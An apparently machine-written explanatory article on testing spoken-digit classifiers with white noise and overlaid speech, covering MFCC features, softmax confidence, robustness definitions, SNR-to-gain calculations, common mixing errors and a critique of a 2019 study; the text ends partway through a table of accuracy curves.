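# Testing spoken-digit classifiers with white noise and overlaid speech

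## What a spoken-digit classifier does and how added sound can mislead it

A spoken-digit classifier is a program that takes a short recording of one spoken word and outputs a digit from zero to nine. It is a type of speech-command classifier, which recognises words from a small fixed vocabulary such as "yes", "no" and "stop". These models are much smaller than the systems that transcribe whole sentences. Warden (2018) explains in *Speech Commands* that a phone has to monitor its microphone all day for a trigger phrase, and that sending all that audio to a server would be costly and bad for privacy, so a small model on the device does the monitoring instead. More recently, *Normalise or condition?* (2026) tests a model of this kind for voice commands on board a drone, with microphones 25 or 50 centimetres from the rotors.

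Spoken digits are convenient for testing speech classifiers because the vocabulary is so simple. In *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018) published AudioMNIST, a set of 30,000 recordings of English digits named after MNIST, a well-known collection of handwritten digits. In 2019 Redden, Bernard and Straub, in *Creating Simple Adversarial Examples for Speech Recognition Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on part of AudioMNIST and then added sound to recordings held back for testing. The network correctly classified 96.8% of the unmodified recordings, about 75% with added white noise (random noise with equal average power at all frequencies), and about 74% with a second, quieter digit laid over the first. They call the overlay attack "virtually undetectable to the human ear", a claim that needs evidence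 about what listeners hear as well as the network's accuracy.

### From a waveform to ten scores

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) transcribes the word "six" as four sounds, [s], [ih], [k] and [s]. When someone says the word into a microphone, the microphone turns the changing air pressure into an electrical signal, and a computer measures that signal at regular intervals. Each measurement is called a sample. At the common rate of 16,000 samples a second, a one-second recording of "six" becomes a list of 16,000 whole numbers, each between −32,768 and 32,767. The list can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate, because capturing a wave takes at least two samples per cycle.

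A plot of the list shows the parts of the word. The [s] is an irregular hiss. The vowel has regular peaks, one for each opening of the vocal folds. The [k] is a near silence while the tongue blocks the air, followed by a short burst and then the hiss of the final [s].

The raw list of samples is still hard to work with, because two utterances of the same vowel never produce the same samples. The program therefore cuts the recording into slices so short that the sound hardly changes within one. A slice typically lasts 25 milliseconds and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, so neighbouring slices overlap. One second of sound gives 98 full slices of 400 samples each. The program also fades each slice out towards its edges, because an abrupt cut would distort the next step.

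That step is the discrete Fourier transform, which measures how much of each frequency a slice contains. For a slice of N samples x[0] to x[N−1] it computes

X[k] = Σ x[n] · e^(−j2πkn/N),

where the sum runs over n and j is the imaginary unit. In words: multiply the slice by a wave that completes k cycles within it, and add up the products. The total is large if the slice contains that frequency and close to zero if it does not. The sizes of these totals make up the spectrum. In the spectrum of [ih] the energy gathers in a few peaks, the lowest at about 470 Hz, and the position of the first two peaks goes a long way towards telling one vowel from another. Hisses and bursts leave much of their evidence at higher frequencies.

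Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the next step copies this. The mel scale converts a frequency f in hertz into units that listeners perceive as equal steps of pitch:

mel(f) = 1127 · ln(1 + f/700).

The range from 500 to 1,000 Hz spans about 393 mels, while the range from 7,000 to 7,500 Hz spans only 71. The program spaces a row of overlapping filters evenly along this scale and adds up the energy under each. The resulting mel bands are narrow at the bottom of the spectrum and wide at the top.

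The program then takes the logarithm of each band's power. If the speaker leans towards the microphone, every band grows by the same factor, which the logarithm turns into an added constant that is easy to discount. An added sound changes the bands unevenly. Where the speech has power S in a band and the added sound has power N, the mixture has on average power S + N. In decibels (ten times the base-10 logarithm of a power ratio), the band rises by 0.04 if the speech is a hundred times stronger than the added sound, and by 20 if it is a hundred times weaker. The quiet parts of the speech therefore change most. Moderate white noise leaves the vowel peaks of "six" almost where they were but fills in the near silence of the [k]. An overlaid digit adds its own peaks and hisses, which are the kind of pattern the network has been trained to use.

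Neighbouring mel bands tend to rise and fall together, so their values are partly redundant. A discrete cosine transform then rewrites the row of values as a sum of cosine curves, the broadest first, and the weights of those curves are the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, or MFCCs. Keeping the first dozen preserves the broad outline of the spectrum, which depends on the position of the tongue and lips, and discards the fine ripple that comes from the pitch of the voice. The classic feature set adds the energy of the slice and two sets of numbers describing how these values are changing, which makes 39 numbers per slice. *The cepstrum, mel-cepstrum and mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs)*, a textbook chapter from Aalto University, says that MFCCs work well, "even if we do not entirely understand why". They are awkward for noise tests because each coefficient is a weighted sum over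 all the bands, so a sound that disturbs a single band can shift every coefficient.

Placed side by side, the slices form a grid with time along one axis and coefficients along the other, which a network built for pictures can process. Redden and colleagues used a convolutional network. Its early layers slide small blocks of weights across the grid and compute a weighted sum at each position, which is large where the local pattern matches the weights. Later layers repeat the operation on the results, a pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small patch, and the last layers combine what remains into ten raw scores, one per digit. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through labelled recordings until the right digit usually gets the highest score.

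### Confidence, and the missing eleventh answer

Raw scores can be any size. A final function called softmax turns them into ten positive numbers that sum to one. If z_i is the raw score of digit i, then

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ exp(z_k).

The classifier's answer is the digit with the largest p, and its confidence is that largest p. *Finite Gaussian Neurons* (2023) uses the same definition for image classifiers. If "six" has a raw score of 4 and the other nine digits have 0, the confidence is 0.86. If the score for "six" rises to 6, the confidence rises to 0.98. Because the exponential grows quickly, modest shifts in the raw scores produce large shifts in confidence.

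Since the ten numbers must sum to one, the classifier cannot output "none of these". It will return a digit even for a slammed door, a second of silence or the word "Tuesday". The lowest confidence it can report is 0.1, when all ten scores tie, and in practice its confidence rarely gets near that. *GIM* (2020), a paper on an alternative design, explains this geometrically. The softmax layer divides the whole space of inputs into regions, one per trained class, so an unfamiliar kind of input has to land in one of them. It may well land deep inside that region, where confidence is high.

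Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested a classifier of handwritten digits. It classified pure random noise as a digit with a mean confidence of 91%, and its mean confidence on real digits that it got wrong was 86%. A confidence of 0.9 therefore does not mean that the classifier is right nine times in ten. Confidence is still of some use for ranking inputs, because a real digit received a higher confidence than a noise image about 90% of the time. How far this helps depends on the data. *FLINT* (2026), a study of radio signals from mobile networks, tried to reject unfamiliar inputs by setting a minimum confidence, but the classifier remained too confident on them for the method to be reliable.

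People who build voice interfaces avoid the problem by adding classes. The standard test that Warden describes has ten command words plus "Unknown Word" and "Silence". The drone system in *Normalise or condition?* has the same two extra classes, with rotor noise in place of silence, so its test also counts how often the rotors alone trigger a command. The network of Redden and colleagues has only the ten digits, so every mistake it makes under noise is another digit. A wrong digit alone therefore doesn't show that an attempt to pass one number off as another has succeeded.

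### Three questions under one word

Researchers say that a classifier is "robust" when it keeps working on altered inputs, and the word covers at least three different questions.

How often is the classifier right when somebody adds random noise? Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, call this corruption robustness and define it as an average. Draw a recording x with correct answer y, draw a corruption c from some set, and find the probability that the classifier f still gives the right answer:

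E_c [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ].

The choice of c does not depend on the classifier. Speech researchers have mostly worked on this question, because street noise, chatter and wind are everywhere. The answer depends a good deal on how the classifier was made. Baranger and Maison (2025), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models to Noise*, compared several network designs and found that training with noise improved robustness in some configurations. The 75% in the 2019 study is for one network trained only on clean recordings.

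Unlike white noise, an overlaid recording contains a digit of its own. When a tester overlays "seven" on a recording of "six" and raises its volume, the result gradually becomes a recording of two people talking at once. "Six" remains the correct answer only because the tester has decided to count the base digit, the one in the original recording. The accuracy figure is again an average, this time over the pairs of digits and volumes the tester selects. It counts "seven" and "nine" as the same error, although "seven" is arguably a correct description of part of the sound and nobody said "nine".

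Then there is the question of what happens when somebody goes looking for trouble. Hendrycks and Dietterich write this worst case as

min P( f(x + δ) = y ), over all δ smaller than b,

where δ is a list of numbers to add to the samples and b is a limit on its size. As written, one δ has to serve for all recordings. Many attacks search afresh for each recording, which can only do more harm. The Gradient's *Speech recognition systems are now vulnerable to adversarial attacks* describes the search as training turned around: training holds the recordings fixed and adjusts the model, while the attack holds the model fixed and adjusts the recording. A demonstration notebook, *adversarial audio examples*, does this to a spoken "one" from AudioMNIST. The classifier's answer changes to nine, with "almost no hearable difference" by the notebook's own account.

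Accuracy under random noise sets an upper bound on worst-case accuracy for added sounds within the same size limit, because a minimum can't exceed an average, but it doesn't set a lower bound. A search can individually adjust the 16,000 numbers in one second of sound, and random noise is very unlikely to produce a combination as harmful as one the search could find. A classifier that gets 75% right in loud noise could get almost nothing right when the added sound is far quieter but designed to mislead it.

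Redden and colleagues call their altered recordings adversarial, although they did not search for sounds that would mislead the network. A random number generator made the noise, and the overlays were existing recordings at five preset volumes. They use the word partly because they define adversarial examples by outcome, as data that resembles natural data and that the network labels incorrectly. By that definition, the noise of a passing lorry can produce one. Hendrycks and Dietterich also note that worst-case tests became so popular that authors began to use "adversarial robustness" and "robustness" interchangeably. The word is also defensible because defenders have to consider crude attacks, and somebody with no access to the model and no technical skill could play a recorded "seven" near a microphone. In that sense, "adversarial" describes who might add the sound, and does not imply that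 the tester has found the worst that such a person could do.

### Changing the recording or changing the training data

In the 2019 study, Redden and colleagues also conflate two kinds of attack. They describe tiny changes to an input that cause a wrong answer, then add that "this type of attack is also called 'data poisoning'" and that it corrupts the network's training. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies these as separate attacks on machine learning. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input to a trained model. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies examples in the training set, which makes the resulting model defective.

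Redden and colleagues measured only evasion. They trained the network once, on clean recordings, and altered only the test files, which left the network itself unchanged. They warn that altered recordings could enter public databases and harm networks trained on them, but testing that would require mixing overlaid digits into the training set, retraining the network, and measuring its accuracy on clean speech. The outcome would depend partly on the labels. A noisy "six" that is still labeled "six" could be used in the kind of noise training that Baranger and Maison found helpful in some configurations, while the same recording labeled "seven" would teach the network a mistake. Even correct labels don't guarantee safety. NIST lists "clean-label" poisoning attacks, in which the attacker has no control over the labels and does the damage through the examples alone.

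## Preparing the recordings and setting the level of the added sound

Besides AudioMNIST, testers can use two other free collections of spoken English digits. The Free Spoken Digit Dataset is a much smaller open project. Speech Commands, Warden's set of 35 short words, includes the ten digits.

| | AudioMNIST | Free Spoken Digit Dataset | Digits in Speech Commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 30,000 | 3,000 | 38,908 |
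| Speakers | 60 | 6 | up to 2,618 |
| Recordings of each digit per speaker | 50 | 50 | up to 5 |
| Samples per second | 48,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |

AudioMNIST is the cleanest of the three. Becker and colleagues recorded 48 men and 12 women, aged 22 to 61, in quiet offices with the same model of USB microphone. The online repository now accompanies a longer 2023 article by Becker, Vielhaben and colleagues. It has one folder per speaker and a file listing each speaker's age and gender, so a tester can separate the recordings by speaker or count errors by gender.

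The Free Spoken Digit Dataset contains nothing above 4,000 Hz, half its sampling rate, so its recordings lack part of the hiss in "six" even without added noise. According to the metadata in Graviti's *Source code for tensorbay.opendataset.FSDD.loader*, all six speakers are men and only two have an American accent. The data set has grown, and different versions are in circulation. TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, distributes one with five speakers and 2,500 recordings, while the copy described in DagsHub's *Free Spoken Digit Dataset (FSDD)* has six speakers. Readers therefore can't tell how large the data set in a study was if the study doesn't name the version.

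Warden wanted Speech Commands to reflect the conditions of a real voice interface. Volunteers recorded themselves through a web page on their own phones and laptops, alone in a room with the door closed. Warden then discarded the quietest clips, cut the rest to their loudest second, paid one listener per clip to type the word they heard, and discarded the clips that failed this check. Each remaining digit was therefore intelligible to at least one listener, though many clips contain some background noise. The Wolfram Data Repository's *Spoken Digit Commands* contains only digits, with 11,000 recordings by 997 speakers selected from the first version of Speech Commands.

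Clean recordings are better for measuring the effect of a known amount of noise, because nearly all the noise in the altered file is then what the tester added. If a clip already has background noise 20 decibels below the word, adding white noise at the same level leaves the word only 17 decibels above the total noise. But a classifier trained only on clean recordings may perform poorly on recordings from ordinary microphones, even with no noise added. Cramer, Stradmann and colleagues (2019), in *The Heidelberg spiking datasets for the systematic evaluation of spiking neural networks*, trained networks on digits recorded in a sound-shielded room and tested them on the digits in Speech Commands. Accuracy was far lower than on the shielded recordings, though still above chance. Networks trained on Speech Commands performed well on the shielded digits.

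### Keeping the test speakers out of training

If a tester shuffles all of AudioMNIST and sets aside a fifth for testing, about forty of each speaker's fifty recordings of "six" land in the training set and about ten in the test set. The classifier can get the ten right because they closely resemble the forty, which the same person recorded with the same kind of microphone. Its accuracy then measures how well it recognizes digits spoken by the sixty people in its training data, but a voice interface mostly has to recognize speech from people it wasn't trained on.

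In *Beyond Accuracy*, Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026) trained seven published designs for recognising emotion in speech twice each, once with a random split and once with the test speakers left out of training. Accuracy was between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points lower on unfamiliar speakers. The largest drop, from 88.1% to 25.0%, was on a data set with only four speakers. The drop should be smaller for digits, because people differ more in how they sound angry than in how they say "six".

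Cramer and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Their collection has twelve speakers, two of whom appear only in the test set. A convolutional network was 8% less accurate on those two than on the other speakers, and the other types of classifier were 10% to 27% less accurate. The inputs were simulated nerve signals from a model of the inner ear, so the figures may differ for a network that uses MFCCs.

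The problem can disappear when a dataset has enough speakers. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) describes a system that recognises Speech Commands words after sending them over a simulated radio link. It reached 93.1% with different speakers in the training and test sets and 92.5% with a random split, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With thousands of speakers and a few recordings from each, learning individual voices does little to help a network. AudioMNIST is more like the Heidelberg collection, with sixty speakers and fifty repetitions, and separating its speakers has no drawback.

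*Spanish and English Phoneme Recognition by Training on Simulated Classroom Audio Recordings* (2022) reports that Speech Commands comes with fixed lists of 9,981 validation and 11,005 test recordings. No test speaker appears in its training set. The official test set of the Free Spoken Digit Dataset is the first five recordings of each digit by each speaker, so all six speakers appear in both the training and test sets. Users of Dataget, a tool for downloading data sets, are advised to split by speaker instead. With so few speakers, it is sensible to train six classifiers, each tested on a different speaker left out of its training, and average their accuracies.

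Adding noise creates another way for test material to leak into training. Some of the papers that Baah-Mensah and Owusu checked had made noisy copies of every recording before splitting the data. The classifier may then have been trained on noisy copies of the test recordings, which will make the drop in accuracy look too small. The data has to be split before the noise is added. In an overlay test, both the base digit and the overlaid digit should come from test speakers.

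### The 2019 classifier

Redden and colleagues kept their test speakers out of the training data. They set aside all 5,000 recordings by ten people for testing and trained on 23,500 others. That leaves 1,500 recordings, the number made by three speakers. They mention splitting the data into three portions but don't describe the third, which may have been a validation set for checking progress during training.

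The network came from a video tutorial by Seth Adams. It passes the MFCCs through four convolutional layers, one pooling layer and three dense layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer. Training ran for 50 epochs, or passes through the training data, and took a few hours on a modest desktop computer.

The tutorial network's clean accuracy of 96.8% amounts to about 4,840 correct answers out of 5,000. Becker and colleagues tested two networks of their own on AudioMNIST, rotating the speakers so that each group of twelve served once as the test set. The network that used spectra averaged 95.8% (standard deviation 1.5 points between groups), and the one that used raw samples averaged 92.5% (2.0 points). The tutorial network was therefore about as good as theirs on clean speech, so a weak starting point can't explain its later drop to 75%.

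Rebuilding it exactly would be harder. *Pipeline for prototyping audio classification algorithms with TF 2*, apparently a copy of the tutorial's code, contains a rewritten version, with instructions for anyone following the old videos to restore an earlier one. *Model Preparation*, a set of student notes on what looks like the old code, describes cutting recordings into segments a tenth of a second long and computing 13 MFCCs for each slice within a segment. Redden and colleagues don't say whether they kept such settings. The settings could matter a good deal under noise, since a tenth of a second may contain only the hiss of "six", with none of the vowel.

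### From a chosen ratio to a gain

Adding sound to a recording means adding two lists of numbers:

y = x + g·n.

Here x is the original recording, n is the noise or the second digit, and y is the altered recording. The gain g is a single number that sets how loud the addition is. The power P of a sound is the average of its squared samples. Multiplying n by g multiplies its power by g², so the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels is

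SNR = 10 · log₁₀( P_x / (g² · P_n) ).

A higher SNR means a quieter addition. At 0 dB the two sounds have equal power, and every further 10 dB divides the power of the addition by ten. Solving for g gives the gain for a chosen SNR:

g = √( (P_x / P_n) · 10^(−SNR/10) ).

PyTorch's *torchaudio.functional.add_noise*, a ready-made function in a widely used machine-learning library, applies this formula to each recording separately.

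Suppose the samples in a recording of "six" have a root-mean-square value of 1,500, so their power, or average square, is 1,500², or 2,250,000. A random number generator supplies noise with a power of 1. For an SNR of 10 dB, the noise is multiplied by a gain of √(2,250,000 × 0.1), or about 474. The gain is 150 for 20 dB and 1,500 for 0 dB.

The tester has to calculate the gain separately for each file. If the gain stays at 474 for every recording, a speaker twice as loud gets an SNR of 16 dB and a speaker half as loud gets 4 dB, so the resulting accuracy mixes easy and hard cases in uncontrolled proportions. Redden and colleagues may have had a similar problem in 2019. They report that some of their noisy files were so bad that a listener might be unable to make out the word, which is consistent with adding noise of one fixed strength to recordings of differing loudness.

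A tester should resample the recordings before adding white noise, or the classifier will receive them at a higher SNR than the one stated. White noise added to an AudioMNIST file has its power spread evenly up to 24,000 Hz. Resampling the file to 16,000 samples a second removes everything above 8,000 Hz, including two thirds of the noise power. Most of the power of speech is below that frequency, so the SNR rises by almost 5 dB. Resampling to 8,000 samples a second, as Becker and colleagues did for their networks, would raise it by nearly 8 dB.

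Redden and colleagues expressed the overlay level as a percentage of the second file's amplitude. They used 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50%, which correspond to gains of 0.1 to 0.5. If both files have the same power, P_x and P_n cancel and the SNR is −20 · log₁₀(g). The table also shows the SNR when the overlaid file has twice or half the amplitude of the base file.

| Overlay amplitude | SNR, files equally loud | SNR, overlaid file twice the amplitude | SNR, overlaid file half the amplitude |
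|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20.0 dB | 14.0 dB | 26.0 dB |
| 20% | 14.0 dB | 8.0 dB | 20.0 dB |
| 30% | 10.5 dB | 4.4 dB | 16.5 dB |
| 40% | 8.0 dB | 1.9 dB | 14.0 dB |
| 50% | 6.0 dB | 0.0 dB | 12.0 dB |

The paper describes the 50% overlay as roughly a third of the total amplitude, because 0.5 is a third of 1.5. It is a fifth of the total power. Both figures again assume equally loud files, and the paper doesn't give the loudness of the ten recordings it used. The assumption affects comparisons between digits most. If the chosen "seven" had twice the amplitude of the other files, a 10% overlay of "seven" would be as strong as a 20% overlay of any other digit, and "seven" would seem unusually effective as an overlay. A tester can avoid this by choosing an SNR and using the gain formula, with the overlaid digit as n. Listeners would have to judge how noticeable the overlay is at that SNR.

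### Mixing errors and how to find them

In Python the addition takes one line of code, and that line can go wrong without an error message. A simple check catches most mistakes. Subtract the original from the altered recording,

r = y − x,

and compare the result with g·n. The two should be the same apart from rounding, and 10 · log₁₀(P_x / P_r) should come out at the intended SNR.

**Integer overflow.** AudioMNIST stores each sample as a 16-bit whole number, which can't exceed 32,767. When NumPy, the usual Python library for numerical arrays, adds two 16-bit arrays, the result is also 16-bit, and sums above the limit wrap round to the bottom of the range. Adding 20,000 and 15,000 gives −30,536. On a plot of the recording, these errors appear as vertical spikes in the loudest parts of the vowels, and they sound like crackling. Each spike spreads energy across all frequencies, so accuracy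 drops for a reason unrelated to the intended sound. Overflow can also spoil the SNR calculation, because in 16-bit arithmetic the square of 1,500 is 21,776 and the square of 200 is negative.

The remedy is to convert both files to decimal numbers first. Redden and colleagues read their files into NumPy arrays, added them and saved the result, but don't mention a conversion. Multiplying a file by 0.1 produces decimals automatically, so the addition probably didn't cause wrapping in their overlays, but saving the sum as 16-bit numbers still could have.

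Converting only one of the files causes a different mistake. Many programs load samples on a scale from −1 to 1, where noise with a power of 1 would drown any recording. In the example above, the samples are whole numbers with a root-mean-square value of 1,500, so the same noise would give an SNR of about 64 dB and be inaudible. The usual symptom is suspiciously perfect accuracy on recordings with added noise.

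When the sum of two samples is too large, a well-written program clips it to the largest allowed value. In 16-bit audio, a peak of 30,000 plus 5,000 of noise becomes 32,767 instead of 35,000. Clipping flattens the tops of the waveform, and this distortion adds frequencies that were in neither sound. It is most common in loud recordings at low SNRs, so it can make accuracy fall faster at the noisy end of a test than the noise alone would. It particularly affects perturbations found by optimisation, because they depend on exact sample values.

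*Solla* (2025), a study of a language model that listens to speech amid other sounds, limits signals to 0.9 of full scale before mixing. The mixture can still clip, since two peaks of 0.9 can add up to 1.8. It is safer to multiply all the recordings, including the clean ones, by the same small factor before mixing. Halving both x and g·n, for example, halves the peak of their sum without changing the SNR.

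Some programs renormalise each finished mixture, rescaling it to a standard peak or loudness. This lowers the speech and the added sound by the same factor, so the SNR stays correct, but the speech is now quieter than in the clean test. At an SNR of 0 dB, rescaling the mixture to the original power of the speech lowers the speech by 3 dB, while at 20 dB the change is negligible. The noisiest files therefore also contain the quietest speech, and the tester can't tell whether the noise or the lower speech level caused an error. *MixCards* (2026), which builds artificial sound scenes, found that renormalising changed levels that had already been matched and often left speech too quiet. It used a limiter instead, which turns the volume down only around peaks, and applied the same reduction to every source.

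In the subtraction check, renormalising leaves a faint copy of the speech in r. If a program multiplies the mixture by 0.7, r contains 0.3 times the original word, and the check would give an SNR of about 10.5 dB even with no noise. The audio player in Jupyter notebooks also rescales arrays by default, so testers who judge the files by ear may not hear the speech at the level that the classifier receives.

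The SNR formula uses average power over the whole file, including any pauses. Silence in the added file therefore makes the nominal SNR higher than the SNR during speech. If the overlaid digit takes up half of its file and the base digit fills all of its own, the pauses halve the overlay's average power, and a mixture labelled 10 dB is at 7 dB while both people are speaking. Silence in the base file makes the nominal SNR too low. If "six" occupies half of a one-second clip, white noise at a nominal 10 dB is at 13 dB during the word. The same setting thus adds less noise relative to the speech in a padded recording than in one from the Free Spoken Digit Dataset, whose recordings have almost no silence at the ends.

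*LibriMix* (2020), a collection of overlapping speech, avoids the problem by setting levels in LUFS, a broadcasting unit that approximates perceived loudness and is unaffected by silence. *Solla* does the same. This method is a little coarse for digits, because loudness meters work in blocks of 0.4 seconds and a spoken digit may last barely longer than that. A tester can instead calculate both powers only over the part of each file where somebody is speaking.

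Removing silence also needs care. The apparent copy of the 2019 tutorial's code has a script that deletes quiet passages. *Preprocessing for Audio Classification*, a blog post that credits Adams's video for this step, explains why it can help. A detector of cat sounds had relied on the silence at the ends of the "meow" files, which faded out when the other files didn't. If the tester adds noise before this step, the script keeps the pauses because they are no longer quiet, and the classifier receives a recording that is longer as well as noisier. The tester can detect this by comparing the lengths of the clean and noisy files after all the processing.

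**Unequal lengths.** The base digit "six" and the overlaid "seven" rarely last equally long, and NumPy normally raises an error when adding arrays of different lengths. Cutting "seven" to fit may remove its last syllable. Padding "six" with zeros keeps all of "seven", but the end of "seven" then plays alone instead of under a louder sound. PyTorch's *AddNoise* also requires equal lengths, but it accepts a separate count of valid samples so that the calculation can exclude padding.

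The tester also has to decide when the second digit starts. Becker and colleagues padded each recording to one second and placed the word at a random position, which is useful for training, but two half-second words placed independently this way may hardly overlap. Warden's clips are cut around their loudest second, which tends to centre the word, so the two digits usually coincide. When mixing files from different collections, the tester also has to check that the sample rates match, because a recording made at 8,000 samples per second lasts half as long and sounds an octave higher when played at 16,000.

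### What to report

To repeat a test, a reader needs enough detail to recreate the altered files and the classifier. The 2019 paper describes the training data fairly well but the mixing much less well.

| Information needed | What Redden and colleagues give |
|---|---|
| Data set and split | AudioMNIST, ten test speakers, 23,500 training recordings; neither the speakers' identities nor the use of the other 1,500 recordings |
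| Classifier | layers, MFCC inputs, 50 epochs and a link to the tutorial code |
| Sampling rate when mixing | missing |
| Noise level | missing |
| Overlay level | 10 to 50% of the second file's amplitude, without the loudness of either file |
| Part of the file used to measure power | missing |
| Treatment of unequal lengths and start times | missing |
| Number format, clipping and rescaling | NumPy arrays saved as WAV files, with no further details |

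A new study should also publish its random seed, so that others can produce the same noise, and preferably some of the altered recordings. For overlays, it should name the recording files it used. Redden and colleagues picked one recording of each digit that their network had classified with nearly full confidence, so someone repeating this with a newly trained network might pick a different ten.

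The percentages narrow down the SNR enough to repeat the overlay test approximately. The paper gives neither an SNR nor a gain for the noise test, so others cannot reproduce it exactly. They could raise the noise until their own network's accuracy fell to 75%, but they would be choosing the level to match the result.

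## Running the white-noise test

A white-noise test measures the accuracy of one finished classifier on the same recordings at a series of noise levels. A reasonable series starts at an SNR of 30 dB, where the noise is a faint hiss, and goes down in steps of 5 dB to −10 dB, where the noise has ten times the power of the speech. The classifier is also tested on the clean recordings. If accuracy at −10 dB is still well above 10%, which is what guessing among ten digits would give, the tester should continue to lower SNRs.

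At each noise level, the program adds noise to every recording, recalculates the MFCCs, and saves the classifier's answer and confidence. It should repeat this with several independently generated noises, say five per recording, because the classifier may get a borderline recording right with one noise and wrong with another. The tester can reuse the same five noises at every level and change only the gain, so that a difference between two levels can't come from using different noise samples. Testing more noises doesn't replace testing more speakers, since all five mixtures contain the same voice saying the same word.

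Testing each of the 5,000 recordings with five noises at nine levels requires 225,000 classifications. The smallest network in *Normalise or condition?* takes about a millisecond for each on a desktop processor, so the whole test would take about four minutes, plus the time to mix the files.

The tester then plots accuracy against SNR. The curve usually starts close to the clean accuracy, drops, and levels off near chance. A test at one level gives only one point on this curve, which isn't enough to show its shape. Two classifiers that both score 75% at 10 dB could score 70% and 25% at 0 dB. Drawing a random SNR for each file doesn't solve this, because the overall score averages over part of the curve. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (2026) used random SNRs between 10 and 15 dB in a quick check of a system that transcribes whole sentences. The white noise raised the share of wrong, missing or extra words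 from 8% to 31%, but a reader can't tell from this figure how steeply errors rose within that range.

Speech researchers have long tested digit recognition at several noise levels. The older Aurora-2 benchmark, as *Transfer Learning-Based Deep Residual Learning for Speech Recognition* (2025) describes it, contains strings of digits mixed with noise from places such as cars, restaurants and train stations, at SNRs from 20 down to −5 dB. In *An Adaptive Psychoacoustic Model for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2016), the recognition rate on this benchmark changed fairly little down to 10 dB, then fell by 14 to 30% from one level to the next. A single test at 15 dB would have missed nearly all of that drop. Columbia University has posted recordings of digit strings with some of the Aurora noises online.

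### How white noise changes the MFCCs

White noise harms the classifier mostly because taking the logarithm of the power in each mel band magnifies changes in the quiet bands. Suppose the noise adds a power of 0.1 to every band. A band with a speech power of 1 rises to 1.1, an increase of 0.4 dB, while a band with a speech power of 0.01 rises to 0.11, an increase of 10.4 dB. The table shows the effect on a simplified spectrum with four bands.

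| | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of the speech | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Level of the speech | 0 dB | −10 dB | −20 dB | −30 dB |
| Power with noise | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.101 |
| Level with noise | 0.4 dB | −7.0 dB | −9.6 dB | −10.0 dB |

Adding the noise reduced the gap between the strongest and weakest bands from 30 dB to 10.4 dB. The noise raised the weak bands to roughly its own level, which flattened the spectrum.

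The MFCCs change accordingly. Skorik and Berthommier, in *On a cepstrum-based speech detector robust to white noise*, write coefficient number p as

c_p = Σ log(S_k) · cos( pπ(k − ½)/N ),

where S_k is the power in band k and N is the number of bands. The first coefficient measures the overall slope of the spectrum. With the levels from the table in decibels, it falls from 31.5 to 10.6. The second compares the two ends of the spectrum with the middle, and it rises from 0 to 5.0. The noise has therefore made the slope gentler and also added a bend that the speech didn't have.

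The problem is worse with real mel bands because they get wider at higher frequencies. If all the filters have the same height, the one at 7,000 Hz is 6.4 times as wide as the one at 500 Hz and collects 8 dB more white noise, while vowels have little power at such high frequencies. Many bands in ordinary speech are weak enough for the noise to dominate. In *Small energy masking for improved neural network training for end-to-end speech recognition* (2020), most band energies lay between 90 dB below and 10 dB above a reference level near the peak of the utterance. MFCCs are computed from the logarithm of each band's energy, so a large decibel change in one of the faintest bands affects them as much as the same change in a strong one.

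Speech programs often correct for a dull or tinny microphone by subtracting each coefficient's average over the recording. This works because the microphone's effect on each band is constant after the logarithm. Skorik and Berthommier point out that it doesn't work for added noise. The same noise can raise a band by 0.4 dB in a loud slice and by 10.4 dB in a quiet one, so subtracting one constant can't undo it. They mixed slices of one man's speech with white noise at several levels and found that the coefficients shifted and their variation shrank as the noise grew. Below a signal-to-noise ratio of about −10 dB, slices with speech looked the same as slices without.

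Noise affects the weakest consonants first. *Rational speech comprehension* (Van Os, Kray and Demberg, 2022) reviews experiments with human listeners and explains that noise easily hides the short burst of a plosive, a consonant such as [t] or [k]. Fricatives, the consonants made with a hiss, are harder to recognise in loud white noise, and one experiment found that recognition of [s] and similar sounds fell more in white noise than in noise with the spectrum of speech. Results differ on which group is more affected, since another experiment in the review found that fricatives withstood noise better than plosives. *A Phoneme-Scale Assessment of Multichannel Speech Enhancement Algorithms* (2024) compared classes of speech sounds at 0 dB and found both groups among the most affected.

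Kong, Choi and Shattuck-Hufnagel (2016), in *Evaluating Automatic Speech Recognition Systems in Comparison With Human Perception Results*, ran a similar experiment on machines. They placed consonants between two vowels, as in "aba", and added white noise at SNRs from 40 to −20 dB. A neural recogniser mostly confused consonants formed at different places in the mouth, such as [t] and [k], and made the fewest errors about voicing, the difference between [p] and [b]. At the lowest SNRs its output was mostly [s], and an older type of recogniser gave mostly [s] at about 0 dB and below. These [s] responses fit Skorik and Berthommier's finding that white noise has a strongly negative first MFCC, since low values of that coefficient are also typical of hissing consonants.

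Loud vowels help a classifier recognize spoken digits in noise, but the vowel doesn't always identify the digit. "Five" and "nine" have the same vowel, so once noise covers the weak [f] and [v] of "five", a classifier has little left to tell the two words apart.

### Accuracy curves for white noise

Published curves for white noise on short commands differ widely, even between networks with similar accuracy on clean speech. The table gives percentages from two studies. *PatchDSU* (Chernyak, Segal and colleagues, 2025) reports F1 scores, which combine the share of each word's recordings that the classifier finds with the share of its answers for that word that are right. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features* (Wang and Nishizaki, 2022) reports accuracies.

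| Network | Clean | 20 dB | 10 dB | 5 dB | 0 dB | −5 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chernyak and colleagues: Speech Commands, trained with background noise | 98.1 | 96.2 | 94.8 | 93.5 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
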